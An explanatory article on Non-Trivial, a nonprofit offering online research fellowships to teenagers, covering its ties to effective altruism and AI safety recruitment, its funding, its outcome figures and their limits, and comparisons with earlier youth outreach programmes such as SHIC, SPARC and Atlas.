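# Non-Trivial and the debate over recruiting high school students into AI safety and effective altruism

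## What Non-Trivial is and how its programmes work

Non-Trivial is a nonprofit that runs free online research programmes for people aged 14 to 20 who have not yet started university. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, and try to act on them. Many of them now think that global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI, deserve the most attention. AI safety is the research, policy and other work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The field started small, and EA funders have spent heavily on recruiting and training people for it, which they call field-building. Most field-building starts at university or later, but Non-Trivial starts several years earlier. People who debate this approach often conflate whether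 the programmes are good for the teenagers who take part with whether they bring people into AI safety who would not otherwise have come.

### From a short course to a fellowship

Peter McIntyre founded Non-Trivial after five years at 80,000 Hours, an EA careers advice organisation, where he had set up the advising service, the headhunting and the job board. In July 2022 he built his first project for teenagers, a free interactive course called *How to (actually) change the world*. It opened with seven lessons of five to ten minutes each, broken up by quizzes, on subjects such as saving lives without medical training, why most attempts to help don't work, and how to make decisions under uncertainty. McIntyre called the project "an EA learning platform for teenagers" in the title of his announcement, which still appears in the *Non-Trivial* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion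 site.

The course had no classmates or teacher, and some early readers doubted that bright sixteen-year-olds would want something so plainly aimed at their age group. The fellowship soon displaced it. Non-Trivial opened applications in December 2022, and McIntyre described the fellowship in *Non-Trivial Fellowship* (2023) as an eight-week online programme with a $500 scholarship for everyone admitted and up to $30,000 in prizes for the best projects. The first cohort was to come from the EU and UK. Projects could involve research, policy or a new venture, and applicants needed no background in EA.

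Non-Trivial's description of its purpose has changed since then. When McIntyre advertised *Two positions at Non-Trivial* (2023) that October, he wrote that it existed to build a community that would take on the most urgent global problems, which he named as "existential risks like advanced AI". (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) He planned to have room for 700 fellows a year by the end of 2024 but did not reach that target, and he cancelled two of the three cohorts planned for that year to make time for hiring. Fourteen months after the job advertisement, McIntyre's *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* (2024) described Non-Trivial as helping bright high school students do "self-directed" research on a topic that interests them. By then Non-Trivial had reviewed whether participants were forming their own views, and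 its first goal for 2025 was for them to feel free to choose their own problem.

McIntyre presented Non-Trivial in the 2023 advertisement primarily as an existential risk programme that enrolled teenagers, and in the 2024 review as a research programme with a moral emphasis. Both descriptions are partly accurate.

### From application to award

Applicants enter an email address, then spend about 25 minutes on brainteasers and 20 minutes on puzzles, according to Borderless' *Research Fellows Program*, an entry in an online directory of student opportunities. McIntyre's *Summer program for high schoolers* (2024) told prospective applicants that the questions in the summer 2024 round covered probability, brainteasers and game theory. There is no fee. Nearly every description gives the age range as 14 to 20, though *Online incubator with mentorship*, a notice with AI-generated text on the movement's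 main website, gives it as 14 to 19.

One of Non-Trivial's targets for 2025 was to raise the number of top scorers on its puzzles from 53 to 100. The puzzles also drew the sharpest early criticism, from a commenter on McIntyre's launch post. The commenter argued that synonym questions were an odd choice for a programme recruiting across Europe because they are far easier for native English speakers, and that showing applicants their scores at the end invites them to game the test. In 2026 Non-Trivial for the first time rejected applications in which it had verified dishonesty.

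Those selected enter the four-week Research Foundations Program, which Non-Trivial called the Finalist Program in 2024. Borderless' *Research Foundations Program* describes weekly worksheets, research toolkits, introductory calls and discussion on the chat platform Discord. Participants think about what they value, look into several global problems, rank them, and draft a plan for a career that does some good. Those who finish get a certificate and a free book. The ranking exercise is the part closest to EA's way of thinking. In *Non-Trivial is hiring a new CEO* (2025), McIntyre asked for someone who would enjoy teaching opportunity cost, counterfactual reasoning (asking what would have happened anyway) and Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a few known quantities).

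Non-Trivial then picks its fellows from the people who have been through the first stage. In 2026 it accepted 137, about one for every three who had finished the Research Foundations Program that spring. The Fellowship takes eight weeks of the summer, and a fellow can work alone or in a team. The work follows a fixed order:

1. The fellow finds a possible project.
2. They study the problem behind it in depth.
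3. They narrow and refine the idea.
4. They build a proof of concept, some small version that shows whether the idea can work at all.
5. They improve it over several rounds.
6. They present the result at a Demo Day.

Each fellow or team has a facilitator who mentors them throughout. In 2024 the facilitators came from Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. Guest speakers that year included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and now works on AI safety, and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about giving helped start EA.

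The 2026 Demo Days ran from 11 to 13 August. In *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers* (2026), Boucher asked outside experts to help score the projects. The prizes were several $10,000 scholarships and eight further awards for particular topics. The sponsors of those eight awards give some idea of the organisation's leanings. Four work on AI: METR, which tests what AI models can do; MATS, which trains AI safety researchers; BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Faunalytics and Animal Charity Evaluators work on animal welfare, and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub works on biological risks. The eighth sponsor was 80,000 Hours, McIntyre's former employer.

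A few fellows go on to a third stage as Research Scholars. Borderless' *Research Scholars Program* describes twelve weeks of at least ten hours a week, with one-to-one mentoring from an experienced researcher. In a more recent description, Non-Trivial gives no fixed length for the stage and promises support tailored to the student's research, university plans and career.

Non-Trivial has changed its payments to fellows twice. Every fellow received $500 in the early cohorts, and by July 2025 the payment was $2,000, according to its EA Forum entry, which McIntyre had last edited. For 2026 Non-Trivial dropped the automatic payment. Fellows could instead apply for project grants of $1,000, three scholars would receive $10,000 each, and the remaining scholars would receive at least $2,000. It awarded $21,000 in project grants, enough for 21 full grants in a cohort of 137, along with $42,000 in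 scholarships and $7,000 in special prizes. Cost probably explains why it dropped the automatic payment. Paying all 137 fellows $2,000 would have come to $274,000, and running both the Research Foundations Program and the Fellowship that year cost about $300,000.

Scholarships360's *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, updated on 5 November 2026, still lists $2,000 for those selected and an extra $10,000 for the best. This differs from Non-Trivial's own 2026 terms, either because outside directories are out of date or because the terms are changing again. Non-Trivial's own terms are the safer guide.

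### What the fellows work on

In the best-documented AI project, from the summer of 2023, three fellows wrote a policy proposal on information security at the companies that build the most capable AI models. They argued that good security is expensive and slows a company down, so a company that neglects it can pull ahead of one that doesn't, and a weak agreement between them gives each a reason to cheat. The fellows concluded that every leading company needs defences that can withstand persistent, well-resourced attackers, even when this is against its commercial interest. They drew on proven practices from other high-stakes industries and on earlier proposals by the AI company Anthropic. The team won both the main prize and a separate prize for AI governance, worth $17,000 in total.

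One of the three later commented under McIntyre's job advertisement that they had previously been interested in cybersecurity and finance but now planned to work on AI safety, or whatever else was high-impact and still fun. Field-builders hope for this kind of change, but this is one prizewinner's account, in a comment meant to encourage job applicants.

Other fellows have chosen projects unrelated to AI. In *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, a member of the July 2024 cohort recalls choosing biosecurity because of the COVID-19 pandemic and an interest in medicine and public health. The fellow then noticed how few laws seemed to govern biological laboratories, especially private ones, and proposed new regulations for private labs. Another fellow developed a psychological scale to measure "scout mindset", an EA term for wanting to see things as they are rather than as one would like them to be.

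The share of projects that concern AI is unclear because the two available lists differ. None of the seven examples in McIntyre's 2024 review is about AI risk. They include a forecasting model for dengue fever, a way to detect plant diseases, an analysis of how people with Alzheimer's walk, and a technology for clearing the upper atmosphere of particles that block sunlight. A couple use machine learning, but only as a tool. The EA Forum lists six projects that fellows wrote up there, and three are about AI: the security proposal, a scheme for helping language models decide under uncertainty, and a method for inferring a designer's intent from an imperfectly written goal. The other three are the scout mindset scale, a study of where to put refuge bunkers for use after a nuclear war, and an essay on quantum computing and existential risk.

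Neither list is a fair sample, because McIntyre chose his seven for a post that asked for donations, and fellows who publish on the EA Forum are presumably the ones most drawn to EA's concerns. But the lists do show that a teenager can go through the whole sequence, and do well in it, without working on AI.

### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was Non-Trivial's largest early funder and supported it with AI and other catastrophic risks in mind. Its first grant, made in July 2022 for general support, came from a budget for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Open Philanthropy's *Non-Trivial* (2023) and Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* (2023) list the later grants under the same heading. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of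 the money that Open Philanthropy gave out. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* (2025) lists the last payment as an "exit grant".

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Future Fund | No separate figure |
| July 2022 | Open Philanthropy | About $1,005,000 |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $315,894 |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,264,691 |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy (exit grant, over two years) | $916,374 |

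The Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. According to the EA Forum's entry, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy had together contributed $1 million as of July 2022. Open Philanthropy's first grant alone would account for that sum, so either the Future Fund's share was small or the total is approximate. Open Philanthropy's four grants add up to about $3.5 million.

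Non-Trivial's heavy dependence on one donor left it with a funding gap. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not name and which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving. That December, McIntyre reported an unexpected gap of about $360,000 for 2025 and about $1 million for 2026, following "Good Ventures' exit from high school programs". He also quoted his lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who wanted Non-Trivial to get funded and whose estimates suggested that it met the organisation's cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach.

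Good Ventures said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was no judgement on the value of the grantees' work. It said that working across so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. Moskovitz went further in a long exchange with members of the movement, arguing that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money. He felt answerable for whatever his money paid for, did not have time to examine all of it, and no longer trusted others' judgement enough to defer to it. He chose to leave areas where he had little conviction and saw a high potential for trouble. He objected when people reduced this to public relations, and he hoped that other donors would step in, partly because he thought the movement relied too much on him.

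The examples that came up in the exchange were insect welfare, wild animals and the moral status of digital minds. Neither Good Ventures nor Moskovitz gave a reason there that was specific to high school programmes. Recruiting minors could well fit a description like "little conviction, high potential for trouble", but it is only a guess that this explains the exit. When Good Ventures became open again to funding some of the abandoned areas in October 2025, including digital minds, the update did not mention high schools.

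The exit grant made up for only part of the loss. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to about $458,000 a year, less than half of what McIntyre had been trying to raise for 2026.

### Under Leaf's roof

In July 2025 McIntyre announced that he was moving to AI safety work and would stay on as a board member. A new philanthropic funder, Carina Initiatives, had committed to pay most of the budget through 2027, provided it had confidence in the next chief executive. The annual budget was then £600,000.

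Jonah Boucher took over running Non-Trivial and also came to lead a sister organisation, Leaf. Leaf offers five-week online courses that tie school subjects to questions about doing good, such as "The Mathematics of Morality" and "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI". Unlike Non-Trivial, it charges tuition, on a sliding scale with free places for families who ask. In late 2025 the two organisations still described a formal merger of their programmes as one possibility. As of September 2026, Non-Trivial operates under the legal umbrella of Leaf's American nonprofit, but their programmes remain distinct. Boucher leads full-time, other staff handle much of the day-to-day running of each programme, and McIntyre is one of three advisers.

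Non-Trivial has been part of another organisation before. In 2023 it was legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's best-known projects. The finances look steadier than they did two years earlier. Carina has become a multi-year anchor funder for the combined organisation, and parents' payments for Leaf's courses also bring in some money. Boucher's team wants to put 1,600 students through the two organisations' flagship programmes in the 2026–27 school year, about twice the number who completed Leaf's selective courses or Non-Trivial's Fellowship in 2026. Applications for the next Research Foundations Program were due to open in October, and Scholarships360 lists a deadline of 4 January 2027.

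## What Non-Trivial's own figures show

### Fewer applicants, higher scores

Non-Trivial attracted over 25,000 applications in its first year of running fellowships, according to *Two positions at Non-Trivial*. It received over 10,000 in 2024, and the 2026 round of the Research Foundations Program drew 3,823. The difference between two running totals suggests roughly 5,000 applications in 2025. McIntyre gave the total as over 35,000 in December 2024, and Non-Trivial's *Support exceptional teen researchers*, a fundraising page for fellows' parents, gives it as "40,000+" after three years of programmes.

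No source explains the fall. The two cohorts that McIntyre cancelled in 2024 presumably account for part of that year's drop. The scholarship doesn't explain the earlier decline, since the amount rose over those years, though dropping the automatic payment may have put some people off in 2026. The early totals could also be inflated if they included everyone who entered an email address, the first step of the application, and then stopped.

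In 2026 Non-Trivial accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants (13.9 per cent) into the Foundations stage. It later chose 137 fellows, or 3.6 per cent of the applicants, compared with about 1.5 per cent in 2024, so by this measure the Fellowship has become easier to enter. Non-Trivial advertises an acceptance rate of 0.75 per cent on its page for parents, but the totals on the same page, 450 fellows from 40,000 applications, give a rate of 1.1 per cent.

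Test scores still rose. Non-Trivial and Leaf reported that the median student accepted in 2026 scored just below the 99.9th percentile for adults on the application puzzles, higher than in any earlier cohort. This may be because most of the missing applicants never had much chance of being accepted. Cheating may also have raised scores, because applicants take the puzzles online, AI models can now help with puzzles of this kind, and Non-Trivial could exclude only the cheating it verified.

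### Completion and ratings

Participants rate the programmes highly, and fellows' ratings have risen. The scores below are out of 10, and Non-Trivial published them without saying how many people responded.

| | Fellows, 2023 | Fellows, 2024 | Foundations, 2026 | Fellows, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the programme | 161 | 132 | 417 of 532 | 125 of 137 |
| Likelihood to recommend | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
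| Good use of time | 8.62 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | – | 8.24 | 8.4 | – |

In 2026, the completion rate was 78.4 per cent for Foundations, about seven points higher than in 2025, and 91.2 per cent for the Fellowship. The Fellowship's rate is impressive for a free online programme that runs through a teenager's summer. The 2026 fellows also gave high ratings even though Non-Trivial had stopped paying everyone $2,000, so the money probably doesn't explain earlier fellows' ratings.

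People who leave a programme are the least likely to fill in a form at the end of it, and 115 of those accepted for Foundations in 2026 did not finish. Their views would probably lower the averages somewhat. Even so, scores like these are decent evidence that most participants enjoy the work and think it worth their time, which is a good part of serving them well.

Fellows' ratings are much weaker evidence of lasting change than of whether they enjoyed the program. Fellows in 2024 gave Non-Trivial 9.2 for helping them engage with the question of how they could make a difference, and 9.0 for helping them take action. A seventeen-year-old who has just presented a project at a Demo Day can judge whether the summer was exciting, but can hardly know yet how it affected their career.

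Some of the less flattering numbers are more useful. Fellows' rating of the worksheets rose from 6.8 to 7.8 after staff rewrote three of them to improve the choice of projects. Fellows rated their expectation of staying in touch with friends from the programme at only 6.3 in 2023 and 7.5 in 2024. *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* also gives one measure that does not depend on participants' opinions, the share of projects that scored above 8 out of 10 at Demo Day. It was 18 per cent, and McIntyre wanted 30 per cent in 2025. Staff score the projects themselves, with advice from subject experts.

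### What alumni have gone on to do

In 2024 Non-Trivial surveyed 454 past participants (176 fellows from the first cohorts and 278 of that year's finalists) and got 164 replies, a response rate of 36 per cent. It learned from the replies that alumni had co-authored a report for the UN and published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. "Some promising alums" also credited the programme with helping them have more impact. McIntyre offered to share those stories privately but published no count of them. Because 290 people did not reply, and those with good news had more reason to, the survey can show that some alumni succeeded but not how common such successes are.

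McIntyre wrote that the programme's impact was hard to assess because participants typically need several years before they can help solve the problems it is about, and only two years had passed since the first cohort. He proposed looking instead at applicants' talent, participants' ratings of the programmes, and individual stories. The lag still applies in late 2026, when someone who joined the first fellowship at 17 is 20 or 21 and quite possibly still studying.

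The newer evidence comes from Non-Trivial and Leaf, which have traced what more than 500 recent alumni went on to do. The highlights include dozens of publications, olympiad medals, youth-run nonprofits, and AI legislation that an alum wrote and that became law in a US state. More than 40 alumni have a named tie to an EA or AI safety organisation.

These results combine alumni of both organisations without a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 40 were Non-Trivial fellows. Leaf is the larger of the two. In 2026, 684 students completed its selective courses, while 125 completed Non-Trivial's Fellowship.

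A "tie" can mean a staff job, a role helping to run a university EA group, or a fellowship at a training programme such as MATS or SPAR. Some of the organisations on the list have little to do with AI. SecureBio works on biosecurity, and Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. So only some of the 40-odd alumni work in AI safety, and the figures don't show how many.

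The 500 are only the alumni whose paths the organisations have mapped, out of a larger total, and people with a visible affiliation are easier to trace than people studying chemistry, for example. Forty out of 500 is therefore not a rate for all alumni, though 8 per cent would be remarkable for people this young if it were.

### The 57 per cent

McIntyre wrote in the 2024 review that about 57 per cent of fellows go on to an Ivy League university or one in the top ten of the Times Higher Education ranking. The same figure appears on the parents' page under "proven outcomes".

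The figure can be rebuilt from his own tables. Of the 48 fellows from 2023 who reported being admitted to a university, 67 per cent, or about 32, had a place at one of these institutions. Of the 37 from 2024, 43 per cent did, or about 16. Together that is 48 out of 85, or just under 57 per cent. But 293 fellows had graduated by then, so the figure covers 29 per cent of them. Many of the other 208 were presumably still at school. Depending on how many of them reached such a university, the true share is between 16 and 87 per cent.

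The 2024 fellows answered a survey at the end of a programme that began in July. Universities make most of their offers in the winter and spring, so most of those 37 people had probably secured their places before the Fellowship started, in which case it cannot have helped them get in.

The average SAT score of 1560 (the SAT is the main American university admissions test, with a maximum of 1600) comes from a similar calculation. It pools 37 fellows from 2023 with 61 from 2024, and is ten points above the Harvard average that McIntyre cites, the smallest possible difference between two SAT scores. According to the parents' page, 30 per cent of Oxford's Ellison Scholars are Non-Trivial alumni. The Ellison Institute of Technology, which pays for those scholarships, named 22 people in its first cohort, 17 of them undergraduates (EIT 2025). If the percentage refers to that cohort, it represents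 between five and seven people.

More complete data would not fix a deeper problem. Non-Trivial picks people for extraordinary puzzle scores, and such people tend to get into famous universities whatever they do in the summer. This is a selection effect, a good result that comes from who was admitted. It is visible in Non-Trivial's own tables. Among the 2024 participants who reported a university place, 43 per cent of fellows were bound for a top university, against 20 per cent of finalists. The fellows had been picked as the stronger candidates and already had higher SAT scores (1558 against 1533), so the gap need not be a benefit of the Fellowship. The percentages also represent only 16 fellows and four finalists.

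A lottery can separate the two explanations. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, followed 2,084 high-achieving American teenagers, nearly all from groups underrepresented in science, who had applied to summer programmes at an elite technical university. Applicants were randomly assigned to receive an offer or join a control group. One of the programmes was mostly online, lasted six months, and included five days on campus. Of those offered a place in it, 57 per cent went on to an elite university, the same figure as Non-Trivial's, compared with 48 per cent of the control group. The programme therefore raised the share by about nine percentage points, and crediting it with the full 57 per cent would make its effect look six times as large as it was.

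Right after the summer, 93 per cent of students in the trial planned to major in science or engineering, whether or not they had been offered a place. The researchers concluded that the programmes worked mainly by teaching students about university applications and getting them to aim higher, rather than by making them keener on science. A Non-Trivial fellowship could likewise help a teenager get into a better university without drawing them into AI safety. Non-Trivial's fellows may also have less to gain in university admissions than Cohodes' students did, if many already know how selective admissions work.

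Some selective programmes have impressive results but contribute almost nothing to them. In *The Elite Illusion*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak (2014) compared applicants on either side of the admission cutoff for exam schools in Boston and New York, which are public schools that admit pupils by test and whose pupils do very well. They found that an offer from one of these schools made little difference to most pupils' later test scores. Non-Trivial's university figures are compatible with the programme having a large effect, a small one or none.

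### What it costs

The 2026 programmes cost $300,000 in total, or $2,400 for each of the 125 completed fellowships. This is close to the roughly $2,000 per student that Cohodes' online programme cost in 2015. The $2,400 figure is a little unfair to Non-Trivial, because the Foundations stage is worth something to the people who go no further. The total cost comes to about $720 for each of the 417 people who finished that stage.

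Both figures may be too low. McIntyre put the annual budget at £600,000 in July 2025, which would be £4,800 for each of 125 fellows. Either spending has dropped sharply since then, or the $300,000 leaves out some overheads. The Fellowship does seem to have become cheaper. In late 2023 its annual budget was about $1 million, and 132 fellows graduated the following year. That would be about $7,600 each if Non-Trivial spent it all, but it may well not have, because two cohorts were cancelled.

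A funder who cares about AI safety would want a different number, the cost per person who takes up such work because of the programme. Nobody can calculate this yet, because it depends on how many alumni enter the field who would not have done so otherwise, and most are still too young to have a career. If the 2026 programmes eventually bring in five such people, the cost is $60,000 each, which most funders in the field would probably consider a bargain. If they bring in one, the cost is $300,000. If every fellow who ends up in AI safety would have got there anyway, the programmes will have added nobody to the field.

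There are reasons to hope the count is above zero. Non-Trivial recruits through partnerships with science, mathematics and debating competitions, so it presumably reaches teenagers who have never thought about AI risk, whereas a course for graduates mostly attracts people who already have. A donor who had met participants through work at 80,000 Hours commented under the 2024 review that Non-Trivial seemed to have been either their first exposure to EA ideas or their first real chance to apply them. This impression from a well-placed observer is about the best public evidence on the point.

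### How to measure the effect

Non-Trivial already holds most of what a better study would need. It turned away 3,291 applicants in 2026, and it has their puzzle scores. People who only just missed a place should be very similar to people who only just got one, so if the two groups' careers later diverge, the programme is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity. If *s* is an applicant's score, *c* the admission line and *Y* the outcome (say, working on AI safety at 25), the effect at the line is

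$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s],$$

the average outcome just above the line minus the average just below it. The method needs a clear line. If staff also weigh essays or character, the researcher has to use whatever overall ranking they produced.

A lottery among borderline applicants would give an even cleaner comparison, because chance alone would decide who got in. It need not shut out the best candidates. In Cohodes and colleagues' trial, the highest-ranked students were guaranteed a place in one of the programmes, and only lower-ranked students could end up without one.

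Non-Trivial could measure the effect of getting into the pipeline at all by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff for Foundations. If it instead compared fellows with people who finished Foundations but narrowly missed the Fellowship, it would learn only what the Fellowship adds.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that 5 per cent of borderline applicants would go into AI safety without the programme and 10 per cent would with it, a very large effect. By the standard formula, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A yearly lottery that admitted 50 borderline applicants and turned away another 50 would take almost nine years to reach that number. Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring earlier outcomes, such as the choice of degree or an application to a research programme, but these are further from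 what funders care about.

Few organisations in the field have tried anything similar. In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, not including Non-Trivial, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims. McIntyre's 2024 review is better in this respect, since it gives a response rate and several sample sizes. The specialist also pointed out that a graduate who gets a job adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good, and none of the 17 had published evidence on this.

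A staff member at MATS, one of the programmes in the audit, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so it picks the strongest applicants and doesn't need to be the only reason they get hired. In an earlier MATS survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The staff member thought randomising admissions would waste the time of expert mentors, who volunteer and choose their own fellows, when the field may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities. The specialist answered that studying past applicants who narrowly missed admission would not require randomising or make any cohort worse.

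That answer seems right, and MATS's argument is harder to make for Non-Trivial anyway. Non-Trivial's participants are years away from a job, so the benefit of speeding up their entry into the field is more speculative. Non-Trivial also pays its facilitators, so it doesn't have to persuade them to help, as it would volunteer mentors.

One objection from the same discussion does apply here: a study of borderline applicants will miss most of a programme's value if that value comes from a handful of exceptional people. The specialist replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for adults who already know the field and are applying to MATS, but less so for a brilliant fifteen-year-old who has never heard of the field.

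The sister organisation, Leaf, has already tried the basic design. Its *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* mentions a 2023 comparison of accepted and narrowly rejected applicants, with disappointing results. But Leaf now also complicates any study of Non-Trivial. In early 2026 it referred 43 of its graduates to the Research Foundations Program, including 23 whom Non-Trivial had first rejected and then accepted after they did well at Leaf. Good candidates evidently fall just below the cutoff, and some get in later through Leaf. A researcher would have to keep them in the rejected group, based on the first decision, and accept that this makes the measured effect smaller.

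Following up the people who stay rejected would be harder. In Cohodes' trial, 65 per cent of the control group answered the first long survey, against 85 to 90 per cent of those offered places, so the main results come from university records. Non-Trivial could look up public career profiles instead of relying on surveys, but its applicants can be as young as 14, so it would need a sound basis for tracking people it had turned down as children. The simplest fix is to ask for permission on the application form.

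## What similar programmes and a movement survey found

Members of the EA movement had been trying to interest teenagers in its ideas for about ten years before Non-Trivial's first fellowship. Some of the people they reached are now old enough to have careers, unlike most of Non-Trivial's alumni. None of the earlier projects closely matches Non-Trivial, so those with more similar methods are better evidence about it.

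### Workshops in ordinary classrooms

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) began in 2016 as a project of Rethink Charity, an EA nonprofit. In 2018 its instructors gave 106 workshops, mostly in and around Vancouver, to 2,580 participants at 40 institutions. A little over half of the participants attended a single session of about 80 minutes. It opened with a "giving game", in which students compared three or four charities and chose one to receive a donation. Instructors then introduced the core ideas of EA, usually without using the name. The other participants took a longer course, typically of three sessions, in which they also ranked global problems and discussed careers.

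The workshops were popular. A quarter of the schools that SHIC contacted booked at least one, many teachers asked the instructors back, and surveys before and after showed small shifts in what students knew and valued. But few students took part when SHIC asked them to give up their own time. In *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*, Bullock and Low reported in early 2019 that they had sent 508 invitations to advanced workshops and that 17 students had expressed interest. Five came in November. Two of them came back in December, on a cold, wet Sunday morning, and nobody new joined them.

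Bullock and Low had called this their most important measure, so they stopped. They suspected that email was a bad way to reach teenagers and that the students were too busy and less interested than the surveys had suggested. They could not check whether the shifts in attitude had lasted, because only 37 of the 388 students who received a survey three months later started it.

The gap between what SHIC's students said and what they did is a reason to be cautious about Non-Trivial's ratings. Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about SHIC, argued in a comment on Shlegeris's *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020) that good students often work hard to be liked by authority figures and may enthusiastically endorse EA views they don't hold very strongly. Non-Trivial's fellows are mostly good students, but they spend eight weeks of their summer on a project, which is a much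 bigger commitment than SHIC ever got. Their persistence is better evidence of interest than their scores out of 10.

SHIC's results were not unusual. In *High School EA Outreach* (2019), Low collected reports from SHIC and several similar projects, and Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours added up what they had achieved. The projects had taken more than five years of full-time work. Mayer counted three students who had joined a university group or changed career because of them, and another 10 to 20 who had eaten less meat or started a fundraiser. He thought this was pretty poor compared with running a university group.

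Mayer had helped to run one of the projects, an annual charity relay of about 1,000 kilometres in Australia. The runners, most of them medical students, stopped at schools and community groups to talk about global poverty. They spoke to some 35,000 people, about 70 per cent of them high school students, but the two people they knew they had influenced most were both at university. One was Peter McIntyre, the founder of Non-Trivial. He was already giving away about 30 per cent of his income when he met the runners at a conference, but he thought that without them he would probably not have made a major career change.

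These results are mainly evidence against teaching whole classes for a few hours, as SHIC did, which isn't Non-Trivial's method. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suspected that talks to unselected university students would have done just as badly. Low thought outreach could work if a project with a strong brand attracted very promising students to a longer, fellowship-type programme. Non-Trivial opened applications for a programme much like that three and a half years later.

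Non-Trivial does share one of SHIC's problems, which is keeping students engaged after the programme ends. Low found that students were more likely to act if they had a lasting connection, such as a sympathetic teacher or a volunteer role. A fellow who finishes Non-Trivial at 16 still has two years of school and then a degree ahead. Hurford thought keeping people engaged through university would be one of the hardest parts of high school outreach.

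### Summer camps for gifted mathematicians

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a closer match. It brings together 30 to 35 American high school students for two weeks, many of whom have placed highly in national or international mathematics competitions. Its European counterpart, ESPR, started in 2016 and took about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Both teach reasoning alongside science and mathematics. They grew out of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clearer thinking and belongs to a community that overlaps with EA. SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching Today's AI Students to Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (2018) that the instructors talk about EA a lot but don't push it.

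Open Philanthropy liked the camps for much the same reasons it later liked Non-Trivial. Its *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016) explains a first grant of $304,000 to SPARC by the talent of the students, the quality of the instructors, and the hope that some students would take an interest in EA and the risks of advanced AI. The grantmakers admitted that they could hardly assess the impact of the camp yet, because it was only three years old and its students were in high school. They renewed the support in 2018. In 2022 they recommended another $700,000 because SPARC "could encourage" students to work on projects related to EA, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality*. They were still describing this effect as a hope, although the first students were by then well into their twenties. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* lists a final grant of $180,000 in August 2024, labelled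 an "exit grant", as Non-Trivial's would be the following year.

Most of the public evidence about what alumni went on to do comes from people who know some of them. Shlegeris knew "a decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni who were working directly on the problems EA ranks highest, and thought some of their work was really promising. One commenter could not think of any alumni of such programmes in the UK or the EU who worked full-time on EA, and guessed that fewer than 1 per cent did. Another replied that at least a couple were at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. A third, who had looked at the results of similar programmes, was excited about the careers of one in three participants but gave good reasons to distrust that figure: the judgement was subjective, the commenter had an incentive to be optimistic, and the figure did not account for what participants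 would have done anyway.

These estimates disagree less than they seem to. A teenager can look very promising at 20 without having a full-time job in EA, and anyone who attended the first European camp in 2016 was probably still studying in 2020. The optimists also argued that a few exceptional people account for most of a camp's value, which would make the average conversion rate the wrong measure.

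Waiting for alumni to build careers hasn't settled how much these programmes help. On the Manifund fundraising page *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, the organisers mention alumni who have founded highly valued companies and published notable research. But these alumni include some of the best young mathematicians in America, who might well have done so without a summer camp. Like Non-Trivial's university figures, the list may reflect who was selected rather than what the programme did for them.

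Participants' accounts are more direct, though there are few of them. One person who first went to ESPR at 17 called it incredibly positive and expected to do more good because of it. The same person knew others who had fairly bad experiences, mostly with the material on rationality, and was uneasy about recruiting people that young at all. ESPR also once failed to protect students from a man later accused of serious abuse. Non-Trivial avoids some of the risks of a residential camp by working online, but it presumably gives up some of the friendship and intensity that alumni remember. This is consistent with its fellows' low expectations of staying in touch with each other.

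The camps have continued after their largest funder lost interest. The organisation behind ESPR now runs several in Europe and Asia, including one about AI and reasoning. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, that camp is free, lasts ten days and is in its fourth year in 2026.

### Scholarships of $50,000

Atlas was the most expensive attempt to attract talented teenagers. In 2022 it offered 100 high school students from around the world $50,000 scholarships and an 11-day summer programme in Berkeley, California. Another 20 places in India came with $12,000 each, 500 finalists received $1,000 each, and fellows could draw on a $1 million fund for their projects. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund each gave $5 million that year, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy later added grants of $1.8 million and $2 million, bringing its funding to $8.8 million, about two and a half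 times the total it gave Non-Trivial.

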